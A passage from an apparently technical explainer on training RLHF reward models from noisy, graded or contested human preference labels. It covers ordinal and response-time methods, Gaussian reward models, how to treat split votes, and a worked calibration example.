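| Weight of 3 or 1 | 2.98 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Share of 95% or 65% | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Weighting triples the damage from a labeling mistake with the strongest grade. Requiring a lead keeps the mistake's gradient capped at 1 but nearly doubles it at the start of training. Only the third method stops the margin from growing.

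The third method also assumes that one person's strong preference predicts a large majority. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* explicitly assumes that a grade matches, on average, the share of the population that prefers the response. This may be roughly true for factual errors, but it often won't be for matters of taste, given that Zhang and colleagues found pairs where some people strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

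Afsharrad and colleagues prefer to learn the meaning of the grades from the data. They place boundaries along the scale of reward gaps, and the probability of a grade with boundaries a and b is

σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

where s is the reward gap. Differentiating the logarithm gives a pull of σ(a − s) + σ(b − s) − 1. If "slightly better" lies between 0.5 and 1.5, this is zero at s = 1, close to 1 when the model firmly disagrees, and close to −1 when the gap is far too large. So every grade except the strongest has a finite target, while the left tail levels off at 1, exactly as it does for the logistic loss. Learning the boundaries does nothing to discount a slip.

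The gains in accuracy are uneven. Across three base models and two data sets, the main version of this method had the best RewardBench average in three of six cases, and the simpler methods won the other three. Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize the size of the errors more. With one base model, ordinary Bradley-Terry training misranked 433 benchmark pairs by an average of 3.83, while their method misranked 282 by an average of 0.50. Some of the drop in error size could come from a smaller scale for all rewards, since their method penalizes large margins.

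They also replaced a quarter of the grades with random ones and saw no loss of accuracy. This test is milder than it sounds, because a random grade on a seven-point scale centered on a tie favors the wrong response only three times in seven. As a result, only about 11% of all the labels were random grades that favored the wrong response.

People may use a scale inconsistently even when they agree about the responses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an easier judgment, which is whether one preference is stronger than another. The model's current margin on the pair with the weaker preference becomes the required margin on the pair with the stronger one. In a test with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 made these judgments, and the model trained on them beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time. A model trained with score differences as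 the required margins beat plain DPO 56.9% of the time. No people took part, so it is still unclear whether human annotators can compare preferences reliably.

### Response times

A quick answer may also signal a strong preference, and recording response times takes almost no effort. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily towards one option or the other, faster when the reward gap is larger, until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The choices follow Bradley-Terry, and with the threshold set to 1, the reward gap equals the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average time.

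Working through that formula gives these times, not counting the time needed to read the responses:

| Share choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.99 |
| 95% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0.29 |

Response times add the most information when people almost always choose the same option. Hundreds of votes might not distinguish a 99% preference from a 99.9% one, but the average response time falls by a third between them. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times avoids this. Between 50% and 60%, however, the average time hardly changes.

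The theory assumes that everyone shares one reward function, but response times might also help explain a split vote. An even vote could come from indifferent people, who should answer slowly, or from two equal groups with strong opposing preferences, who should answer quickly. This is an inference from the model, and careless clicking would look the same as strong opposing preferences.

So far the evidence comes from simulations. Even in their test on real images, Sawarni and colleagues simulated both the choices and how long they took, using the same drift-diffusion model that their loss assumes. Reading two long chatbot responses takes far longer than glancing at two pictures, and the reading time would depend on the text.

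### Reward models that predict a distribution

A Bradley-Terry reward model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. A *Gaussian reward model* gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60/40 split can now come from a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or from a gap of 2.5 with one of 10. In principle this distinguishes two similar responses from two that divide people sharply.

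Pairwise comparisons alone can't show which it is, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points this out and proposes adding two yes-or-no judgments about each single response, one on whether it is above a low standard and one on whether it is above a high standard. If the standards are at 0 and 2, a response that passes them 84% and 16% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Pass rates of 63% and 37% give the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.

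On MultiPref, the Gaussian model trained with added judgments from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, against 71.7% for Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares. On the human preferences in PPE-P, it was slightly behind, at 58.2% to 59.3%. Without the added judgments, the Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley-Terry. The judgments supply a strong model's opinion of every response, which could explain the gain by itself. They also come from one judge, so the learned spread may partly measure how hard that judge is to predict rather than how much people differ.

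Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how annotators' scores spread over the five-point scale. On HelpSteer2, it identified strongly contested pairs better than their mean-and-variance model did (0.65 against 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5), but it chose the preferred response slightly less often than Bradley-Terry did. For now, such models seem more useful for finding contested pairs than for predicting which response in them is preferred.

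### Should contested pairs count?

Some researchers hold that split votes are evidence about people's values and belong in the training data. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a problem of social choice, like an election, and objects to seeing annotators only as noisy sensors of an objective truth. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue against using a single reward function, because it must rank one response higher, however small the gap, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's choice.

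One approach is to train several reward models so that, on each pair, the share of models that score A higher matches the share of people who prefer A. If people vote 3–2 for A, three of five models should score A higher. Each reward model is then used to train a separate language model, and the system can show several answers, let users choose a model, or pick one at random. About 1/ε reward models are provably enough for an average squared error of ε, though finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general.

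The opposing view is that a contested pair carries little information about which response is better, so it should have little influence. Houliston and colleagues treat ambiguous pairs much like mislabeled ones. One of their methods subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each reward, but when the two responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel and the pair keeps its full influence. Their preferred method therefore scales the rewards instead. Chittepu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this view. When they represented weak and strong preferences equally, their model ranked more of the weak pairs correctly but wrote worse responses than when strong preferences appeared more often. They suspect that it had overfitted to noise in the weak pairs.

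GDPO is also meant to down-weight contested pairs, but it does so only early in training. At z = 0, a 3–2 pair has a fifth of the pull of a 5–0 pair. Because GDPO multiplies the 3–2 pair's margin by 0.2, that pair's pull fades later. From about z = 2.5 it pulls harder than the 5–0 pair, and at z = 5 it pulls eight times as hard. The best margin for the 3–2 pair is infinite, as it is under the sigmoid loss. A developer who wants contested pairs to stay weak would do better to multiply the whole vote-share loss by 2q − 1, which keeps the 3–2 pair's best margin at 0.41.

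Neither approach guarantees that a model's answers will reflect the vote. Under the vote-share logistic loss, the best margin for an evenly split pair is zero, which returns the odds between the two responses to those of the reference model. If the reference model wrote A nine times as often as B, a model trained to that margin will too. Leaving the pair out would have much the same result, unless training on other pairs had moved those odds.

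Keeping contested pairs makes the most sense when the developer can offer more than one answer, or when the disagreement reflects different values, as with whether to comply with a sensitive request. Down-weighting makes more sense when the model must give one answer and people have no firm view. It works poorly when annotators disagree because the better answer is hard to recognize, since those pairs need a more expert annotator.

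### A worked choice

Suppose a developer has 20,000 pairs with one label each. They draw 400 at random, hide the labels, and ask five careful annotators to judge each pair. The five agree on 240 pairs and split on 160.

The original label contradicts the panel on 24 of the 240 unanimous pairs. This suggests an error rate of about 10% on clear pairs, with a plausible range of 6% to 14%. The estimate may be slightly too high, since some of the 24 labels could be honest minority views that nobody on the panel shared. An expert also reads some of the unanimous pairs, in case all five annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

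The 160 split pairs need a different check, so the annotators judge 50 of them again two weeks later. They repeat their first choice 90% of the time. Most of the disagreement is therefore stable, and the data is a mixture of slips and real differences. If they had repeated only 60% of their choices, clearer instructions or more votes would help more than a different loss, because no loss can recover a preference that people don't hold.

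For the single labels, the developer chooses the noise term with ε = 0.1. The developer adds half of the relabeled pairs to the training data with their vote shares, holds out the other half for testing, and also trains with plain logistic loss for comparison. Since a poor β can hide the difference between two losses, the developer tries 0.1, 0.3 and 1 with each. The final choice of β depends on the product. If the model should give both kinds of answer when votes split 60/40, β has to be near 1, but if it should give a single consistent answer, 0.1 may be fine.

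The last step is to check calibration on the 200 held-out pairs. The developer groups them by the model's predicted probability σ(z) and compares each group's average prediction with the panel's votes. Some mismatch is unavoidable with five votes per pair. On a 60/40 pair, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.048 against the observed vote share. Halpern and colleagues warn of the same bias in measured calibration error.

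Suppose that in one group of 40 pairs, the model predicts on average a 92% chance that a voter will prefer its favored response, but only 140 of the 200 votes (70%) agree. In log-odds, the model is at 2.44 and should be at 0.85. If its log-odds are too large by the same factor in every group, multiplying the rewards by 0.35 fixes the problem, and so does making β 2.9 times as large in the second stage of RLHF. But if the model also predicts 95% on the clear pairs and 95% of those votes agree, the same correction would lower that prediction to about 74%. In that case the reward gaps are the wrong size relative to each other, and the developer has to change the loss, lower ε or collect more votes on the contested pairs.
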